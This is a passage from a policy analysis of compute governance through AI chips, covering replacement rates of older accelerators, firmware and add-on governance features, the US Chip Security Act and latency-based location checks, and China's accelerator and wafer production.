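Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training computation when it came out. It found 149 such models, trained on 14 chip designs, and measured the time from each chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. Excluding chips that might still be in use, the median was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 years for the five most modern, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

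If the replacement time in the table comes from these medians, it is too long. A chip that lasts 3.9 years from its release has only 2.9 years left if its successor arrives after one year. With gaps of one to two years between generations, the range of 2.7 to 3.9 years becomes 0.7 to 2.9 years, and the total becomes 1.7 to 6.9 years.

But the medians also understate how useful old chips are. Half the designs lasted longer than the median, and AI companies can still use a chip after it stops training the largest models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, which can run on older hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI also rents most of its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. The two errors have opposite effects, and it's not obvious which is larger.

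### How quickly do new chips outnumber the old ones?

A simple calculation gives a second way to estimate the replacement time. Suppose the world's installed computing power grows by a factor *g* every year, all new chips carry the feature, and nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years the total is *gᵗ* times what it was at the start, while the old chips still provide the same amount as before. Their share of the total is:

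*1 / gᵗ*

The latest figure for *g* is about 2.5. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown by about this factor per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is the growth rate of new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. An estimate from early 2026 was higher, at 3.3, because it covered the years since 2022 and so included the surge in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant.

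| Yearly growth | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Time until the old share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% | 5.7 years |
| 2× | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3.3 years |
| 2.5× | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% | 2.5 years |
| 3.3× | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 1.9 years |

If total computing power keeps growing at its current rate, most of the estimates of replacement time look about right. Old chips would provide 8 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9 years, the two periods given by Petrie and Aarne, and about 3 percent after the four years credited to CNAS. Scher and Thiergart's lower figure of two years seems too short for a circuit in the die. Old chips would still provide 16 percent of computing power two years after redesigned ones went on sale, and the redesign itself takes at least a year.

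The formula also fits the previous change of generation, when Nvidia's Hopper chips (which include the H100) replaced Ampere (which includes the A100). According to Epoch AI's data, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 4.6 times between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024. The formula predicts that the chips in use at the start would have 22 percent of the total at the end. The actual share of Ampere and earlier generations was 23 percent.

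Not all new chips will carry the feature at first, because old designs stay in production. This may not add much time. In the third quarter of 2025, about a year after Blackwell went on sale, the older H100 and H200 made up only 5 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold.

Slower growth would delay replacement more. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the exponential trend can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the share of old chips would take almost six years to fall to 10 percent, instead of two and a half. An agreement that restricted AI chip production would also delay replacement, because it would limit the supply of chips with the feature.

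#### The old chips are still there

Old chips can remain in use even as their share of computing power falls. Ampere's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 87 percent to 21 percent in those two years, but its total rose by about 11 percent because Nvidia kept selling the chips for a while.

The longer the redesign takes, the more computing power will lack the feature. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents now and the total multiplies by 2.5 each year, there will be 100 million without the feature after a one-year redesign and about 1.6 billion after a four-year one. Growth will probably slow before then, but the difference would still be very large. Once new chips had the feature, the share of computing power without it would shrink at the same rate in both cases, so the delay would affect only the absolute amount.

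Companies will eventually retire their old chips, but estimates of how soon vary. The Chip Letter, citing the Economist, reports that the big cloud companies typically assume a life of four to six years, while others think two to three years is more realistic. The investor Michael Burry thinks this accounting will understate the companies' costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro disagrees, partly because better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

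This argument is about when an old chip stops earning enough to justify its electricity and data-centre space. Whether the chip still works and who has it matter more for governance. A cloud company that retires an accelerator may sell it, and the buyer may care much less about running costs.

### What could the remaining chips still do?

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and might average 40 percent of that in practice. At that speed, 100,000 H100s, only about 2 percent of the H100s and H200s sold, could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five months.

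A much smaller group of old chips could also exceed the amount of training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Over 100 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times that amount.

These chips will soon be too slow to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold each year. After three years at that rate, a frontier training run would be 125 times as large as Grok 4's and would take the same 100,000 H100s about 50 years.

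Whether the old chips matter depends on what a government is worried about. If it wants to control whichever models are most advanced, chips without the feature lose their importance within a few years, much as Petrie and Aarne assume. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous, such as the ability to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the old chips remain a problem for as long as they work. The problem probably grows, because improved training methods get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Ansari lists this among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

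#### Running trained models

Using a finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights of a model with about 600 billion parameters at one byte each. Someone who stole such a model, or downloaded a published one, could run a copy on that one server, though serving millions of users would take many more servers.

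Alpine Macro expects demand for inference to keep old chips in use. It argues that inference often doesn't require the latest hardware, and that owners can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

But old chips are losing ground faster in agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. This work depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and newer systems are much better at both. If capacity continued to grow 4.6 times a year, today's chips would provide only 5 percent of it after two years, instead of 16 percent.

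Older chips may still become more useful in absolute terms, because developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains some of this decline, but the other improvements also benefit anyone who still has an old chip.

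### What can reach chips already in use?

#### Firmware

A firmware update is the quickest substitute. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie roughly estimates that a licensing scheme would take three months to reach a proof of concept and six to reach a sturdier version. He thinks it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some gaming GPUs in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it was doing. But those limits are not an encouraging precedent, because Nvidia accidentally removed one of them within weeks by releasing a test version of its driver.

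Besides offering weaker protection against tampering, a firmware scheme depends on somebody installing it. For designs still in production, the manufacturer can easily load the new firmware before the chips leave the factory. CNAS suggests doing this for exports to places where buyers are likely to divert chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner of a chip already in use can decline the update. A licence could require recent firmware, but only on a chip that already needs a licence to run. Thieves and smugglers have no reason to install the update that would add the licence requirement.

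Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If these five companies cooperated, firmware updates could reach most existing chips within months, provided the hardware supports them. The other 29 percent already came to more than 4 million H100-equivalents, so a group that wanted to avoid the updates would still have many chips to choose from.

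Software can also add simpler functions. Nvidia seems to offer location verification as an option already, and some US bills would require location checks.

#### Add-on parts

A guarantee processor in a network card or expansion slot, with an enclosure around the machine, would give stronger assurance than firmware. Petrie and Aarne think an outside group with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, and that it could be deployed within 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate. If it isn't, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers. Scher and Thiergart give a lead time of 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. They note that a separate processor is easier to design because it doesn't need to be nearly as fast as the accelerator.

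Somebody then has to visit the machines to fit the parts. If all 4.3 million H100s and H200s were in eight-chip servers, there would be about 540,000 servers, and at two hours each the work would take about 540 person-years. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips could manage that quite easily, so finding the machines and getting permission to open them would probably be harder.

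Retrofitted parts can add governance features to existing hardware, which a new die design can't do, but an owner may be able to disconnect them. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted parts may be especially important in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips and so keep using older ones.

#### Monitoring from outside

Some kinds of monitoring need no change to the chip. For billing, cloud companies already record how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates the use of these records as "currently deployable", along with inspections and coarse monitoring of electricity use. Together, these methods could cover a large share of existing chips while chips with built-in governance features are still being designed.

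Each method has gaps. Billing records cover only one provider at a time and miss companies that own their chips. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling without other evidence, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. Small operations are hard to notice. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as 200 H100s use at full power.

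Outside monitoring also can't stop a chip. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but if the owner keeps the accelerators in its own building, the monitors can only report what they see and leave the response to a government.

#### Replacing the chips early

The remaining option is to scrap the old chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes this as very expensive, but perhaps the only choice if nearly all AI hardware needs strong security. The H100s and H200s alone cost about $108 billion when new, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000 each.

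The article estimates that rebuilding the capacity of the major data centres would take 3 to 5 years, but current production suggests that it could happen faster. If total computing power doubles every nine months, the industry adds as much in that time as all the older chips provide. Once redesigned chips were in full production, owners could in principle replace all their old chips in less than a year by giving up nine months of growth. Few companies would volunteer for that, and a government that ordered it would have to make sure that owners destroyed the old chips instead of selling them.

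## Does any law now require features in the die?

No American law requires a governance feature in the logic die, and no other country appears to require one. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling that Congress had not passed as of early December 2026. It would make companies show that the AI chips they sell abroad haven't gone to prohibited destinations such as China, which they could do with the accelerators they already make.

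Smuggling is a real problem. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

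### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits the Trump administration with technical help and industry with useful feedback. Three months later, he proposed adding a slightly different version to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

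The central term is "chip security mechanism", which can be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. Huizenga's June text gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic statements from an American company, or another one that the Commerce Department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- a location check in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
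- any other mechanism that the department thinks can show, with significant confidence, that the chip hasn't gone to a prohibited destination

The first two need no technology on the chip. An earlier version, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025, required a mechanism "that permits location verification". In the 2026 versions, such a mechanism is one of several options, and the Commerce Department decides which to accept.

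The bill covers accelerators and computers for data centres already under US export controls, plus close equivalents. It leaves out ordinary CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt, including those in many of the world's largest data centres. An accelerator already abroad would apparently be covered only if it was transferred within that country or sent to another.

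This would be a small programme by government standards. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Checking for circuits in the die would require inspectors in fabs and many electron microscopes.

### The deadlines

If the June version became law at the end of December 2026, the schedule would be:

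| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to require | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement based on that study, if any | Up to 2 more years | December 2030 |

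The first requirement is limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That effectively rules out new circuits in the die, since nobody seems to have built even a prototype of the off-switch.

Some supporters of chip controls think even this schedule is too slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement instead of a year, and assumes that pressure from industry explains the change. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". If an owner knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment elsewhere, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. This is a good objection, and the Commerce Department could address it in its regulations without a change to the bill.

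The June version is also a little weaker than the one the committee passed. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the first requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable", and the final rule had to require companies to report chips that failed a check. In June, Huizenga tied the first requirement to whatever the Commerce Department recommends in its report, and made the reporting rule optional.

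### Could the bill lead to features in the die later?

The study of stronger mechanisms is the part most relevant to the die. The Commerce Department would repeat it every year for three years after the first one. The department would have to examine ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them, including each method's cost, its effect on performance, and any new vulnerabilities it might create. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Hardly any good public estimates of that cost exist, so the study would be useful even if no regulation followed.

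The department could then require the stronger mechanisms on exported chips. The timing would suit a new die, because four years from enactment is the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for redesigning the leading accelerators. But the department would not have to impose the requirement, because the bill uses "may" where, according to Rehman, the May 2025 version used "shall".

Huizenga's text also contains three limits that matter here. It doesn't direct the Commerce Department to:

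- require anything that could hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which disables a chip outside an approved area)
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware
- apply the requirements to a company that only fabricates chips designed by others

Petrie's off-switch is clearly a kill switch. A guarantee processor that only monitored and reported might be acceptable, but the same limit would apply to one that could stop the accelerator. The exemption for fabricators is almost the opposite of a participating-fab rule, because TSMC would have no duty to refuse a layout without the feature. The duty would fall on designers and exporters instead, although the department could still ask TSMC for information about exported chips.

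The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the first limit as an explicit ban on kill switches, but the wording seems weaker. It bars reading the bill as *directing* the department to require a kill switch, but doesn't forbid the department to require one. Another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. A future administration might therefore argue that it could require a kill switch under general export-control law, though that would go against the bill's obvious intent and would probably face a lawsuit.

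### How can a chip prove where it is?

The location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance from which the chip could have replied in that time.

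The calculation is:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler might have a radio link, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 450 kilometres. If several landmarks time the chip's replies, it must be within range of all of them.

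An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Suppose a company tells the Commerce Department that its accelerators are in Singapore, when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a landmark in Singapore would need at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, so a reply in 3 milliseconds would be impossible.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds. The chip's signing time, detours in the cables and delays in network equipment must all fit within that time, unless the server can safely subtract them. That accuracy therefore seems realistic only if a landmark is nearby and the chip responds quickly and predictably.

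An export check often doesn't need to be that accurate. Telling Singapore from Shenzhen is easy, but locating a chip near a border is harder. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so accuracy to within 80 kilometres would be enough there, but 200 kilometres would not.

#### Why it can run on existing chips

The server does all the timing, so the chip needs only a private key and a way to sign messages. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already use both for remote attestation. A software update could add the signed reply to the server, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports that working prototypes exist on H100s. Unlike an off-switch, this wouldn't require new chips.

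The check works only if the key stays secret. If a smuggler extracted the key from an accelerator in Shenzhen and loaded it into a cheap computer in Singapore, the computer could respond in the accelerator's place. Researchers have already extracted such keys from server processors. A new circuit in the die could protect the key better, and this is perhaps the most natural route from the later studies to a hardware requirement.

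A smuggler could also leave the chip offline. The server would detect that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was or what it was doing. The chip would keep working, because the bill doesn't require anything that would stop it. The missing reply would give the Commerce Department a reason to investigate the buyer and perhaps refuse it more chips. That could be quite effective against a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but much less so against a shell company that has already disappeared.

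### Is it ready to use?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that many data centres are not connected to outside networks, and that someone should validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before a law requires it.

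Nvidia has apparently been more positive in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said that when he raised the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

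Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone is weak evidence. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia itself as saying that software-based location checking is "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the product could prevent smuggling.

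A prototype on an H100 shows that the method works, but not that it would work reliably for millions of chips in dozens of countries, including chips owned by people trying to cheat. The bill's supporters say the industry is asking for evidence from large-scale use while opposing such use. Theirs is the stronger argument, mainly because the bill doesn't require location checks. A data centre with no outside connection could have an audit instead, and the Commerce Department could begin with the buyers it trusts least.

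#### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia also objects with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that it doesn't want those things either. It describes location software that the owner can see and control, and that couldn't slow the chip down or read its data. It rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip for the same reasons, and because Clipper needed new hardware. Companies would hold the location data themselves and tell the government only about evidence of smuggling or tampering.

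That last assurance is too strong for the June version. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require designers, manufacturers and sellers to supply the information it needs. The rest of the answer is convincing for location checks, but supporters of an off-switch couldn't use it, because they would be asking for new hardware that can stop a chip, which the Chip Security Act's supporters have promised to avoid.

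### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators planned to include it and two other chip bills in a package of amendments to the Senate version. The other two concern sales rather than chip features. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

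The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, which Rehman expected in December. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes passage more likely, but the committee's members were still asking for the measures to go into the final bill.

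Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This would be much closer to Petrie's usage licences, and would put a licence check into American law for the first time. The check could still run in firmware, however, so the bill might not require a new die.

### Other countries

The European Union's AI Act relies on developers to report how much computation they used to train large models, and sets no requirements for chips. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build basic security into digital products, with most of its requirements applying from December 2027. It is meant to protect owners from hackers rather than to restrict how they use their devices.

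China doesn't appear to have a public rule that requires governance features in its own accelerators. This is weaker evidence that no requirement exists than it would be in Europe, because Chinese agencies can instruct companies without publishing the instruction. China has mostly objected to American features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a year later the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

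Huizenga's text allows for the possibility that American rules will lead buyers to choose foreign chips. The Commerce Department would have to assess each year how competitive those chips are. It could waive the bill's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and conflicted with national security, and if other export-control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules.

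## Which AI chips come from fabs outside such a rule?

The foreign chips that could undercut an American rule are mostly Chinese. Only a handful of companies can make logic dies on processes of 10 nanometres or below, and those outside China that do so in volume are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. (Names such as "7 nanometres" refer to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same space.)

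### Who makes the dies?

| Fab owner | What it makes for AI | Governments that could bind it | Under a US-led rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Most of the world's leading accelerators | Taiwan; United States | Inside |
| Samsung | Some dies for Nvidia and others | South Korea; United States | Inside |
| Intel | Mainly its own processors | United States | Inside |
| SMIC | Most accelerators made in China, including Huawei's | China | Outside |
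| Hua Hong | Small volumes, just starting | China | Outside |
| PengXinWei, Dongguan Guangmao | Development work and planned production linked to Huawei | China | Outside |

SMIC is China's largest foundry and the third largest in the world. It is already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, so the United States has little left to threaten it with. The US and its allies can slow SMIC down by withholding machines and spare parts, but they can't control which chip designs it manufactures.

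If the Chinese government wanted a governance feature in Chinese accelerators, it could probably get one quite easily by refusing advanced fab capacity to designs that lacked it. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments help decide how much of this capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and smaller companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

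The other Chinese fabs are much less important so far. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong can now make 7-nanometre-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry in August, so Hua Hong's output must have been very small then. PengXinWei runs test production for Huawei. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city government, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres.

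### How many accelerators does China make?

The most detailed public estimate is in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, which Epoch AI updated in September 2026. It compares Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, with Nvidia:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed with four-bit numbers (Ascend 950 and B300) | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second |
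| Memory speed (same chips) | 1.6 or 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Its share reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

That figure compares Huawei with Nvidia, but assessing a rule for fabs requires comparing China with the world. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80 percent, which would bring the Chinese total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's share of world production is about 60 percent, like its share of existing computing power, the world total is around 39 million. Chinese companies would then account for about 3 percent of the AI computing power made in 2026, and some of their chips still contain dies from TSMC.

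#### How good are the chips?

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. It is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100 at calculations with the eight-bit numbers that developers often use for AI.

Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but this depends on the measure. Epoch's own totals imply that the previous model, the 910C, counts as about 0.8 of an H100, because it has much larger logic dies. The 910C may do a little worse in practice. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, estimates that it runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the H100's speed, though the article appeared on a minor news site and deserves less weight.

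Software widens the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better with large systems. It sells one that links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and the larger number can make up for some of the weakness of each chip.

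Huawei is also moving faster than planned. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up. The earlier launch gives Huawei a better chip but doesn't increase its wafer supply.

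#### Why do the estimates differ?

Epoch AI based its estimate of Huawei's chip production on memory supply, which it considers the main limit on that production for now. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, worked out which Ascend models could use it, and added up the chips. Its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units.

Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that the figure of 1.5 million chips may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is only $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950. The revenue per chip could also be low because the cheaper version brings the average down and because Huawei may keep some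 chips for its own cloud business.

Annual totals also depend on whether an analyst counts wafers or sales. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. A wafer that SMIC starts in June 2026 therefore becomes a product in 2027.

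The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is much more pessimistic about Huawei, saying that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This can't be right if the starting point is 880,000 H100-equivalents, because a hundred times that would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026. But it could be right if CFR left out chips with foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimates imply that accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory account for only about 120,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred times that is 12 million, or about half of Nvidia's output in 2026 and presumably less than half in 2027.

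Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. By a rough calculation, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario, so Chinese output could grow quickly from its present low level.

### How can a fab make accelerators without the newest machines?

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern for each layer of a chip. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. None has gone to China, because the Netherlands has blocked their export there since 2019 under American pressure. SMIC uses an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which has a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

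The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

*half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process and is about 0.28 in good conditions. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. Standard EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 11 nanometres.

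The tightest patterns in a 7-nanometre process have a half-pitch of 15 to 20 nanometres, so a DUV machine can't print them in one go. It needs multipatterning, which builds up a fine pattern from coarser ones. A common version works like this:

1. The machine prints a set of lines with wide gaps between them.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, then etches it away everywhere except on their sides.
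3. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin strips of film, so there are now twice as many lines.
4. If the pattern is still too coarse, the fab does the same again and gets four lines for each original one.

TSMC started making 7-nanometre chips with only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography in 2018, a year before it used extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in commercial production, and it made Nvidia's A100 on that kind of process. DUV alone is therefore enough to make an accelerator that was the best in the world in 2020.

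The extra steps take time, add chances for error, and get harder with each generation. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 percent, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold density lead through 2030.

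Older transistors also use more power for the same work. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. Its circuits were denser than before, but it was still much less efficient than foreign rivals. An owner with plenty of electricity can tolerate this inefficiency more easily in a data centre than in a phone.

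#### How many of the dies work?

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work. *China Semiconductor Fabrication*, an unsigned web page from 7zi, puts it at 30 to 50 percent, compared with more than 80 percent at TSMC, but the page is weak evidence.

A simple formula gives at least an idea of what to expect. If defects are scattered at random, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the yield for a die of area *A* is:

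*yield = e^(−D × A)*

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. Applying the same defect rate to larger dies on a 300-millimetre wafer gives:

| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 320 |
| One die of an Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 |
| One die of an Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 |
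| A die about the size of an H100 | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend has two logic dies, so a wafer would provide about 25 of the 950s but only 7 of the 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller in the newer chip. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same strategy among Chinese designers in general, who make small dies to get a reasonable yield and join them with advanced packaging. Real yields may be higher than the table suggests, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

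#### Does SMIC have enough wafers?

Analysts disagree about what limits China's AI chip production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited 7nm capacity a more immediate problem than chip design, while Epoch AI thinks memory is holding Huawei back.

Both could be right. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's current output of advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, which Tom's Hardware reports as a monthly figure. At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,600 wafers a month, leaving Huawei plenty of capacity. But 30 million phone chips a year would take another 8,000 wafers a month, and because Huawei gets priority, the other designers would have to share what is left. If the Ascend 950's yield were only 10 percent, its dies would need more than 12,000 wafers a month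 and Huawei would run short as well.

China aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years, and one of Nikkei Asia's sources says it wants to add 500,000 more by 2030. If the first 100,000 all went to Ascend 950s at the yield in the table, they would be enough for 30 million chips a year, or about 15 million H100-equivalents. Memory makers couldn't supply enough memory for nearly that many chips.

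The bank UBS gives a higher range for current capacity, 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Its figures are consistent with Nikkei Asia's because UBS counts every process at 28 nanometres or below, and most of those wafers could be for much simpler chips.

### Is China close to making its own lithography machines?

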